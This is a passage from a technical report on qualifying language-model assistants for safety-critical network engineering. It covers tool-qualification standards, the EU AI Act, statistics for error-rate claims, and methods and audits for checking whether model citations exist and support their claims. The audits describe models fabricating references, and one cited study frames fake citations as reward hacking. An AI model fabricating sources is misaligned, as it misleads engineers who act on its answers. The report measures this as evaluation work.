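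At level 4, the draft highly recommends evidence that the tool's developer specified its architecture and tested each module. A language model's developer could hardly supply this evidence, because the model's billions of weights contain no modules that anyone designed to a specification. A long record of successful use would not make up for the missing evidence, since the draft gives usage history less weight at that level. Near the most critical functions, a language model can realistically be used only if something dependable checks its output.

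### Classifying three uses of a language model

The standards classify tools for building products, so they apply only by analogy to advice for network operators. By that analogy, three common uses of a model might be classified as follows.

| Use | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a manual | T1 if nobody acts on the answer alone | TCL1 if the engineer reads the quoted clause |
| Proposing a diagnosis | T2, or T3 if it leads straight to a repair | TCL2 or TCL3, unless data from the device can settle it |
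| Writing a configuration | T3 | TCL1 with a strong independent test, TCL3 with a quick glance |

The definition of T1 excludes tools that contribute "indirectly", which can rule out a chatbot used only to explain a manual. If an engineer reads a chatbot's explanation of `maximum-paths` and then types the command from it, the chatbot has contributed to the configuration. El-Sayed also considers T1 a weakness of the current standard. A tool in that class needs no qualification or risk analysis, even when its errors affect safety. A chatbot labelled as a reading aid could therefore enter a safety-critical workplace without either.

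A diagnosis can miss a fault, which is the typical T2 error. It can also report a fault in a healthy network and lead an engineer to change something that works. T2 does not cover this second error, because a code scanner's false alarm normally wastes some of a programmer's time but leaves the product unchanged.

The classification for a configuration depends mostly on how it is checked after the model writes it. Suppose the model proposes a change to the router that serves an emergency call centre. Engineers have good grounds for expecting to catch a serious error if an emulator runs the change and places a test call to the centre, but not if a colleague skims the text at two in the morning, even though the model and its error rate are the same in both cases.

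### Standards for AI are still in draft

Committees are writing rules specifically for AI and functional safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment kept safe by a conventional safety function, and AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions. A language model that writes configurations or code for a safety system would belong to the last group. But a technical report describes methods and risks, and nobody can certify a product against it.

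The TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to go further by including requirements in its first part. BSI, the British standards body, lists much the same scope for the series and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. The first part entered the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The third part, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, a company that wants to qualify a language model must adapt standards written for compilers and test programs, and persuade an assessor that the adaptation is sound.

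### The EU's duties for safety components

European law is also behind schedule. The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, design it for human oversight and make it suitably accurate and robust.

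These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies among the reasons. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

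The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also redefine a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph exempts AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but the next paragraph removes the exemption for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

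Whether a reference tool counts as high-risk depends on which of those paragraphs a regulator emphasises. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). In *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission gives examples for digital infrastructure and lists a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. It excludes tools for managing trouble tickets and "AI-based interactions with technical user guide for network maintenance", a phrase that closely describes a chatbot that answers from a manual. The Commission warns that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

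The examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile. An AI system that detects anomalies and supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. One that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A system that warns of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads is not high-risk either. The stated reason is that a false warning does not itself create an outage. This reasoning is weak by the standards of tool qualification. An operator who trusts a false warning may switch loads needlessly, and one who relies on a system that fails to warn may do nothing when the grid is in trouble. Under ISO 26262, engineers can rely on a human check only to the extent that they can justify confidence that it works.

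The Digital Omnibus also affects who has the evidence. The provider determines a system's intended purpose, and the company behind a general chatbot is unlikely to describe it as a safety component. If a telephone company repurposes the chatbot as one, it takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then normally hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the telephone company could have to prove the safety of a model that it cannot inspect.

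### How many error-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a tool has the same probability *p* of giving a wrong answer in each of *n* independent cases. The probability of no errors at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were so high that this probability was under 5%, an error-free run would be surprising. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so

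*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes the 3,000 error-free cases mentioned earlier, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the tool makes one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases with only that one error.

El-Sayed applies the same arithmetic to software that runs continuously. For level 1, the least demanding of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, El-Sayed uses a target of one failure in a million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target requires three million hours, or about 342 years, of operation without a failure, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 million hours. A manufacturer with 1,000 identical units in service could accumulate three million hours in about four months, but each higher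 level takes roughly ten times as long.

Published tests of engineering assistants are far too small for claims of this kind. If TelcoAI had answered all 41 of its expert questions perfectly, the result would have shown only that its error rate was below about 7%. A perfect score on Cornetto's 231 broken networks would have put the bound at about 1.3%. (Neither result was close to perfect.)

The number of cases is also easy to inflate. A tester could take 30 questions about routing and ask each one with 100 different router names, making 3,000 cases. If the router's name doesn't affect whether the model knows the answer, the test counts as only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%. The cases must also represent the work. Three thousand questions about common commands do not support a claim about firewalls that carry emergency calls. Engineers will have to construct most of the cases for those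 firewalls, since a company may change one only a few times a year.

### From an error rate to a risk

An error rate alone does not show whether a tool is safe enough. An error causes harm only if nobody catches it, and some errors do far more harm than others. The residual risk of one use is

*e* × *m* × *h*,

where *e* is the error rate, *m* is the chance that people and tests miss an error, and *h* is the harm a missed error does. If a tool can fail in several ways, the engineer adds up the products.

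Take an invented telephone company that makes 100 changes a year to firewalls on the path of emergency calls. A language model writes the changes and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers miss 20% of those errors, and each missed error blocks 450 emergency calls, about as many as failed in the Optus outage. The expected harm is

100 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 450 = 90 blocked calls a year.

That is one serious outage every five years on average. If the company also places an emergency call in an emulator before each change, and this catches 95% of the errors that reviewers miss, the figure falls to 4.5 calls. Without the emulator, switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors would lower it only to nine.

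Suppose the same model also suggests 10,000 `show` commands a year and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Even if engineers miss half of those errors, they waste 250 queries and block no calls. The model's one error a year in firewall changes matters far more than all 500.

Engineers should be careful with the middle factor, *m*, because it can depend on the others. Reviewers presumably miss the plausible mistakes, which are the kind that language models tend to make. They may also check less carefully as a tool improves. If the model's error rate halved to 0.5% but the share of errors that reviewers missed rose from 20% to 50%, the expected harm would rise from 90 blocked calls to 112.5. An average can also hide how bad a single event would be, so a company may reasonably set a separate limit for disasters.

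### Why hardware failure rates don't carry over

A published error rate for a language model differs from the hardware failure rates that engineers are used to calculating with, which describe random failures from physical causes such as wear, corrosion and heat. Two identical pressure sensors seldom wear out at the same time. If each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being out of action, the chance that both are out is one in a million, so a second sensor adds a great deal of safety.

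A language model's errors are mostly systematic, El-Sayed's term for failures caused by flaws in how people specified, designed, built or maintained something. Every copy of the software has the same flaw, so running two copies doesn't help. A model that has learned the older IOS form of `maximum-paths` may give it to every Cisco 8000 owner who asks. Several attempts may all fail because of the same gap in what the model learned, although its word choice is partly random, which can make the mistakes look like random faults.

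Two models from different companies may also make the same errors if they learned from the same outdated forum posts. An engineer who multiplies their error rates assumes that their errors are independent, which nobody has shown.

A hardware failure rate measured at one plant also applies at another if the temperature, load and maintenance are similar. A language model's error rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model gets everything right except questions about one software release, and those make up 1 in 1,000 questions in a test. Its measured error rate is 0.1%. A company that has just installed that release on all its routers could get mostly wrong answers from the same model, because most of its questions could be about that release.

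El-Sayed writes that safety engineers usually treat software assessment as qualitative. They examine how a team specified, built and checked the software, and do not rely on a failure rate alone. But outsiders can examine little of that process for a language model, so they depend more on testing than they would for a compiler. This makes it important to test each type of question separately.

### When an update voids the evidence

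IEC 61508 requires engineers to qualify each new version of a support tool. For a compiler, this may take some days every few years. Developers of language models release new versions every few months, and a model that improves on average can still get worse at one type of question. Strictly, the 3,000 error-free cases are evidence only about the version that produced them.

A company can also change an assistant's answers without changing the model, by rewording its standing instructions, adding manuals to its document store or giving it a new command to run. Any of these changes may introduce errors, so the company needs to record the whole setup along with its test results, as IEC 61508 already requires for T2 and T3 tools whose output becomes part of the recorded design.

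Repeating the tests takes little work if a program can mark the answers. If an expert needs five minutes for each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. A company can avoid some of this retesting by staying on one version, and if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody else can change or withdraw it. But a frozen model falls behind better ones, and it will lack information about equipment released later unless retrieval supplies the manual. Tests with published answers are also less reliable for a new model, because its training data may include them.

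Evidence about a separate checker stays valid longer than evidence about the language model. If a company relies on an emulator to catch bad configurations, it can replace the language model without requalifying the emulator. The company should still test the new model, which may make kinds of mistakes that the emulator doesn't catch.

### The cost of keeping a useful tool out

Critics object that demands like these deny engineers help that may be better than what they have now. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine-learning decision support can let operators make "more informed and faster decisions during critical moments". CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, also sees a role for AI where operators face too much data and too heavy a mental load. Neither is writing specifically about language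 models, but the argument easily extends to them. The alternative to an unqualified chatbot may be a tired engineer using an outdated manual, and nobody requires that engineer to complete 3,000 cases without an error.

The Optus outage partly supports this objection. An assistant that pointed out the step missing from the 2022 procedure might have prevented the outage, even if it was often wrong about other things. Suppose engineers pick an outdated procedure for 2% of changes when working alone and 1% when using an assistant. During every month the company spends qualifying the assistant, they would then pick outdated procedures twice as often as they would with its help.

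Raposo (2026) makes a legal version of the complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo regards the 2026 amendments as mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time.

It is fair to compare the assistant with a tired engineer, but the comparison requires both error rates, and a company that has not tested its assistant knows at most its own staff's. The assistant's errors may also be worse in kind, because a systematic error in a shared tool can reach every site where someone asks the same question, while a tired engineer makes a mistake on one night at one site.

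A better reply is that companies can grade the requirements by consequence and reversibility. The draft edition of IEC 61508 already does something similar when it ties the required evidence to a tool's effect on safety and to the means of catching its errors. For a telephone company, the grades might look like this:

| Use of the model | If it is wrong | Can engineers undo it? | Reasonable demand |
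|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a clause or suggesting a `show` command | Lost time | Yes | A source that the engineer can open |
| Diagnosing a fault | A missed fault or a needless repair | Usually | Evidence from the device, and tests that include healthy networks |
| Changing a router with a tested backup | A short local interruption | Yes, with automatic rollback | A verifier or emulator, and a staged rollout |
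| Changing the path of emergency calls | Callers cannot get help | The setting, but not the lost calls | Qualified checks, thousands of test cases and human approval |

Under such a scheme, the assistant that might have spotted the missing step at Optus could go into use almost immediately. An engineer would check each warning against the network's design, and checking a false one would take a few minutes. The absence of a warning would prove nothing, so the company would have to keep all its existing reviews. Meanwhile, engineers could have the model draft riskier changes, compare the unused drafts with what they actually did, and build up the test cases needed for a higher grade.

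Grading depends on someone knowing the consequences in advance, and an engineer's question may not reveal them. A company can reduce this risk by grading the equipment instead of the question. If someone asked how to isolate a firewall, the software would look it up in the company's inventory, find that it carries emergency calls, and apply the strictest requirements, however harmless the request seemed. If the inventory is out of date, the software will apply the wrong grade.

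## How citation accuracy is measured

A tool could meet even the least strict of those demands, a source that the engineer can open, by linking to a genuine manual that has nothing to do with the question. Two vendors could both advertise "95% accurate citations" when one counted documents that exist and the other counted documents that support the answer. Engineers need separate results for five tests: whether the source exists, whether its details are right, whether it supports the claim, whether it is the current version and applies to the equipment, and whether every claim that needs a source has one.

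### Checking that a source exists

For academic references, software can search large databases. Crossref holds the publication records behind DOIs, OpenAlex has wider coverage of preprints and open-access work, and Semantic Scholar adds computer science and biomedicine. The search has to tolerate small differences, because a reference may shorten a title or list only the first author. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched all three databases for 69,557 references generated by ten models, and scored each possible match out of 100:

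score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model drops one word from a ten-word title and gets everything else right, the reference scores 94.

Naser counted references scoring 80 points or more as confirmed and the rest as hallucinated, and the results depend heavily on this threshold. References scoring 65 to 79 made up 58% of those counted as hallucinated. A model with web search found 71 of 75 references sampled from that band, and 8 of 75 that had scored below 65. If those samples are typical, about 60% of the references counted as hallucinated were to real works. The threshold can also be too lenient, since a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and counts as confirmed.

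*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared only titles and required 90% similarity, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. Its program checked 2.2 million references in published conference papers and flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month looking for the flagged works by hand. Of these, 51% were valid, 19% were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources, and 29% were invalid. The assistants also checked 400 references that had passed and found none invalid. A pass from such a program is therefore good evidence that a work exists, but a flagged reference still needs to be checked by hand.

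Some researchers record a third result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) labels a US court case "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated" if a case-law database has no match for it. Database checks alone agreed with hand-assigned labels for only 46% of a sample, so Naboulsi had a language model with web search re-examine every reference that the databases had not confirmed.

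Web addresses need a different check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked each address by requesting the page and, if it did not load, looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Pages with an archived copy were classed as offline, and addresses without one were counted as hallucinated. In one experiment, paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors left 10–20% of addresses undecided. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a full browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

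### Manuals, internal procedures and paid-for standards

Many genuine sources that engineers use would fail these checks. The three databases index scholarly work, and router manuals rarely have a DOI. A company's own procedures should not be in any public database. A public catalogue may list a paid-for standard, but a program cannot confirm what clause 7.4.3 requires without the text. The Wayback Machine doesn't help with manuals behind a customer login because it can't access them, so if the vendor moved one, its old address would look invented.

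A company would need its own register of engineering documents. For each document, the register would record the identifying details listed earlier for an engineering citation, any corrections, and whether the document is in force, withdrawn or superseded (and by what). It would also list all clause and table numbers, so that a program could reject a citation to "section 9.3" of a guide with eight sections. The register would include documents the company does not own, so that a citation to an unlicensed standard would be marked "exists, text unavailable" rather than as a fabrication.

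The register must also indicate which kinds of document it lists in full. If it lists every 3GPP specification, a citation to one that isn't listed is almost certainly fabricated. But a manual's absence is very weak evidence of fabrication if the register includes only some manuals.

### Checking the details

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* scored nine fields of each reference, such as author, title, venue and DOI. It accepted details from any citable version of a paper, since many papers exist as both a preprint and a journal article. Three models with web search got 83.6% of the fields right but only 50.9% of the references entirely right, so it matters which figure a vendor quotes. If the errors had been spread randomly across fields, only about a fifth of the references would have been entirely right. Errors cluster in the same references partly because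 a model sometimes describes a different paper, which makes the author, title and venue all wrong.

Naboulsi classes an incorrect reference as a slip if it still identifies the work, as with a wrong year or venue, and as a fabrication if it doesn't. A real title listed with another paper's authors is a fabrication because no work has that title and those authors.

Citation checks need to be stricter about versions for engineering documents than for research papers. A preprint and its journal article usually report the same finding, but two releases of a 3GPP specification may contain different rules. A program that checks engineering citations should therefore allow some variation in the title but require the exact edition.

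### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures of whether citations support an answer. They built on a test by Rashkin and colleagues called "attributable to identified sources". A claim passes if a reader would accept it with the words "According to the cited pages" in front of it. The measures are:

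citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need a source.

An answer that cited every page on the web for every claim would have high recall and very low precision. A citation that supports only part of a claim still counts towards precision if the claim's citations together fully support it and no single citation does.

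Suppose a model answers a question about a router upgrade with 10 claims and 12 citations:

| Claim | Citations | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | One each | Each source fully supports its claim |
| 7 | Two | Each source supports half of the claim, and together they support all of it |
| 8 | Two | Both sources exist, but neither supports the claim |
| 9 | Two | One source supports half of the claim, and the other does not exist |
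| 10 | None | The claim has no source |

Eleven of the 12 sources (92%) exist. Eight of the 12 citations support their claims (six for claims 1 to 6 and two for claim 7), so precision is 67%. Seven of the ten claims have full support, so recall is 70%. The vendor could truthfully advertise the 92% figure, although the reader cannot fully verify the other three claims.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, instead give half a point for any partial support, which would lower the precision here to 7.5/12, or 62.5%. Researchers also disagree about which claims need a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that some statements need no citation, and that the usual definition of precision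 may penalize extra sources too heavily. Requiring a source seems right for any command, number or condition that an engineer might act on.

The score also depends on how much text counts as one claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang treat each sentence as one claim, but a sentence such as "the router supports 256 paths from Release 24.4.1 on the listed hardware" can be wrong about the limit, the release or the hardware. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a later method, ALiiCE, that splits sentences into single claims before scoring them.

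An answer can have high citation precision and recall without being useful. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) found that returning the first passage from a search, with a citation to itself, earned almost perfect citation scores. Users' ratings can't replace these scores, because in the audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, the answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

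### Who judges whether a source supports a claim

Experts can read each source and decide whether it supports the claim, but this is slow, so researchers often use software such as an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the first implies the second. The model Gao and colleagues used matched human judgements 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. The model outputs only yes or no, so it cannot identify partial support.

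A general language model with written instructions can also judge whether a cited passage supports a sentence. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and trained human assessors label thousands of sentences and their cited passages as full, partial or no support. They agreed on 56% of the pairs. Agreement rose to 72% on another set of questions, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, which may have influenced them. The assessors also made mistakes. When another person re-judged 537 pairs, the new labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors' (0.07).

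GPT-4o was also more lenient. In the set that people labelled from scratch, they found no support in 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. With half a point for partial support, the same citations score 53% on the human labels and 64% on GPT-4o's. People and GPT-4o still ranked the systems in a similar order. A company can therefore use a language model to help choose between tools, but it should compare the model's scores with its own experts' judgements before using them to decide whether a tool meets a fixed safety threshold.

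Agreement between a model and human annotators can be much higher. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three human annotators on five classification tasks. The annotators also agreed well with one another, so the categories were probably clearer.

Some published comparisons involve no experts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores eight language models against labels from a council of six other models, so a model may score well by making the same mistakes as the council. The council's members disagreed more than twice as often about whether a source was relevant as about whether it supported the claim, typically when the source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. For example, one test claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines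 it as an infinite one. Relevance and support therefore need to be judged separately.

A language model also needs the text of the source to check a citation. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that models without citation records to check against rated how well referenced an answer looked, not whether its references were real. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, whether each of 100 references was valid. Half of the references were valid, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, but the models averaged only 38% even with online search.

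### Is it the right version for this equipment?

Someone who reads only the claim and the cited passage cannot tell whether the passage applies to the reader's router. The nearest published measure comes from law. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, score each citation in Chinese legal research reports for existence (*E*), fidelity (*F*) and applicability (*A*). Fidelity means that the report describes the source accurately, with its conditions and exceptions. Applicability means that the source supports the particular claim and not just a narrower or related one. The trust score is

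trust = average of *E* × *F* × *A* over all citations.

Because the scores are multiplied, a source that scores zero on any test scores zero overall. An engineering version would add the product, software release and date to the applicability test, and a program could compare these with the register and the router's settings. In the worked example, suppose two of the seven fully supported claims rely on a manual for a different release. Existence, precision and recall stay the same, but only five of the ten claims have a source that both supports them and applies.

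A trust score should be reported with a measure of coverage, because Li and colleagues give a report with no citations a perfect 1.0. Adding a search tool does not always raise the trust score. When they gave one model a tool for finding court cases in addition to its tool for finding laws, its legal evidence score rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but its trust score fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

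Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and influenced it. Reading the source cannot show whether it influenced the statement, so researchers change the documents and see how the model's output changes. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* describes a test in which a model answers from five passages. The researchers copy four words of its answer into a passage it did not cite, then run the model again. One model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

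This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three collections of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a collection based on other web pages. The models were small, with 7 billion weights. The researchers ran a control without the planted words and subtracted its result. In one variant, the models cited the altered passage in 79–90% of cases, but this doesn't show that the planted words led to the citations. The control figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model was already citing for something else.

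An engineering team could run a simpler test by changing a limit from 256 to 192 in a test copy of a manual. If the tool still answers 256 and cites the altered page, it is relying on its training and could miss a real change in the next release.

### Flagging suspect references without a database

Naser tested three methods that need no lookup. One is to put the same question to several models. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model named matched a database record, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more named. (The 16.5% is not the accuracy of a typical model. About 58% of all the references matched.)

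Another method is to ask one model three times and compare the references it gives. References that appeared in at least two of the answers matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. A real reference tends to recur because the model learned it in training, whereas a fabricated one is partly a random guess.

The remaining method is a classifier that scores a reference from its text alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the real references but only 5% of the fabricated ones. Given one real and one fabricated reference, the classifier rates the fabricated one as more suspect 87.6% of the time. For models whose references were not in its training data, the average was 83.4%, ranging from 67% for Kimi K2.5 to 92% for GPT-4o-mini.

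Naser measured all three methods against the database matches, so the false alarms described above also affect these results. The study also covered small and mid-range models without retrieval. For engineers, the bigger problem is that models agree most about famous works. Three models might agree on a handbook for the older IOS software, while perhaps only one would name the obscure release note an engineer needs. These methods are useful for deciding which references to check first, but the references that models agree on still need to be checked.

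### A test that an engineering team can run

A team can combine these measures to test a tool on its own documents.

1. **Fix the rules before the test.** Naboulsi froze the questions and published the hypotheses and exclusion rules before running any model. A team should likewise write down the tool's version, its documents and what counts as an error. It should also use the prompts that its engineers use, because Naboulsi found that merely asking for citations made chat-trained models fabricate far more of them.
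2. **Sample questions from real work.** Naboulsi used equal numbers of questions about well-known sources, obscure sources and sources that do not exist. A team can draw the first two groups from old tickets and add questions whose answers changed between releases. For unanswerable questions, it can ask about an invented command or a point that a standard leaves open. A second engineer should search the documents to confirm that they contain no answer.
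3. **Let software do the routine checks.** A program can look up each document, edition and clause in the register, compare quotations word for word, and check that the source covers the equipment in question.
4. **Have two engineers judge support separately.** They should label each citation as full, partial or no support without seeing each other's labels or a language model's, and a third engineer can settle disagreements. A language model can take over some of the work once the team knows how often it passes citations that the engineers reject.
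5. **Report each result on its own.** Besides existence, precision, recall and applicability, the team should report how many unanswerable questions the tool declined and how many answerable ones it declined needlessly.
6. **Weight errors by consequence.** If *wᵢ* is the weight of question *i*, and *eᵢ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, the weighted error rate is the sum of *wᵢ* × *eᵢ* divided by the sum of *wᵢ*.

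Suppose a test has 80 lookups with a weight of 1, 15 diagnoses with a weight of 10, and 5 questions about the path of emergency calls with a weight of 100, for a total weight of 730. Tool A gets only eight lookups wrong, so its plain error rate is 8% and its weighted rate is 8/730, or 1.1%. Tool B gets one lookup and one emergency question wrong, so its plain rate is 2% but its weighted rate is 101/730, or 13.8%. The team should agree on the weights before it sees any results, since different weights could reverse the ranking. Five emergency questions are enough to raise serious doubts about Tool B, but approving Tool A for that work would require the thousands of cases calculated earlier.

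## How often citations fail

Few engineering teams seem to have published a test like that one, so most of the evidence on citations comes from academic references and, more recently, law. The best current models hardly ever cite a section of law that does not exist, even from memory, and models that search the web usually give links that work. Fewer studies have examined whether the cited source supports the claim, and their results are worse. An engineer can reasonably use a good current tool's citations to find the relevant passage, but still has to read it to check that it supports the claim.

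### References written from memory

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references by hand. According to Naser, they found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist.

Audits from 2026 cover many more models and at first sight show little progress. Naser asked ten small and mid-range models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share of references that failed the strict database match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references were invalid. The rate was lowest for DeepSeek V3.1, at 14.2%, and highest for Tencent's Hunyuan, at 94.9%.

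Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer models, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the responses, the title the model gave matched no paper in four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

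| Audit | Models | References or responses | No matching work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | 2 | 636 | 18% and 55% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 331,809 | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | 10 | 69,557 | 11% to 57% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | 24,518 | 10% to 98% |

The 10% at the bottom of the last row is the rate for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore declined about half the requests but gave only about three fewer fabricated references per hundred requests than Sonnet 4.5.

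### Why the rates differ so widely

All three 2026 audits included DeepSeek V3.1, with very different results. Xu and colleagues found 14.2% of its references invalid, while Naser's strict match rejected 28.9%. In the biomedical test, only 45.4% of responses named a real paper with a working identifier. Most of that variation must come from differences between the tests.

The measured fabrication rate depends partly on what counts as fabricated. When Naser lowered the threshold for a match, the range across models shrank to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and DeepSeek's rate halved to 14.0%. Most of the references that failed the strict match were distorted versions of real ones, and only 6% bore no detectable resemblance to an indexed paper.

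Topaz and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required the title, identifier, journal, year and every listed author to be correct. Only 14.9% of all responses met it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 met the stricter standard in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%. The usual mistake across all the models was to give the correct first author and invent the others. Under both standards, a real paper counted whether or not it supported the passage.

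Citations fail more often in obscure subjects. In Naser's audit, the failure rate ranged from 26.6% for AI to 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that this is because structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals, which leave fewer traces online. Xu and colleagues found a similar spread within computer science, from 28.8% for research on language to 80.2% for digital libraries. Citations to recent work fail even more often. Of the references that models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Many papers from 2025 came out too late to be in the models' training data.

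The fabrication rate also depends on how the request is worded. All ten models in Naser's audit fabricated a larger share of citations when asked for recent advances (74.1% overall) than when asked for the most influential papers (55.0%). Both figures exceed the audit's overall rate of 42%, presumably because other prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from.

Naser argues that asking models for citations causes fabrication, based on 3,030 control responses that contained no references. But the control prompt included an instruction not to cite anything, so this result shows only that the models followed it.

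Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence on how the request affects citations. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot under different citation rules. Documents written under stricter rules had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such rules more often contained unsupported claims about concepts. The sample is small, but the pattern agrees with Naboulsi's finding about requests for citations. If a company tells its chatbot to cite a source for every statement but doesn't give it any documents, the chatbot may only add false citations to claims it would otherwise have left unsourced.

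Newer models do not always cite more reliably. In Naser's audit, the rate of failed citations fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. The Haiku rate also rose under the looser match, from 19.2% to 22.8%.

### Models that search the web

A model with a search tool can copy a reference instead of recalling it. Xu and colleagues found that turning on search made no consistent difference, but they used a third-party service that may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

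In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published an audit of ten commercial systems with search, all from 2025 or earlier. They examined the web addresses the systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not load, and the researchers counted between 3% and 13% of all the addresses as invented.

Two of the ten were deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of them, while Google's ordinary search models invented less than 5%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the 5.4% to 8.8% invented by OpenAI's ordinary search models. The gap therefore reflects these particular products more than deep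 research in general.

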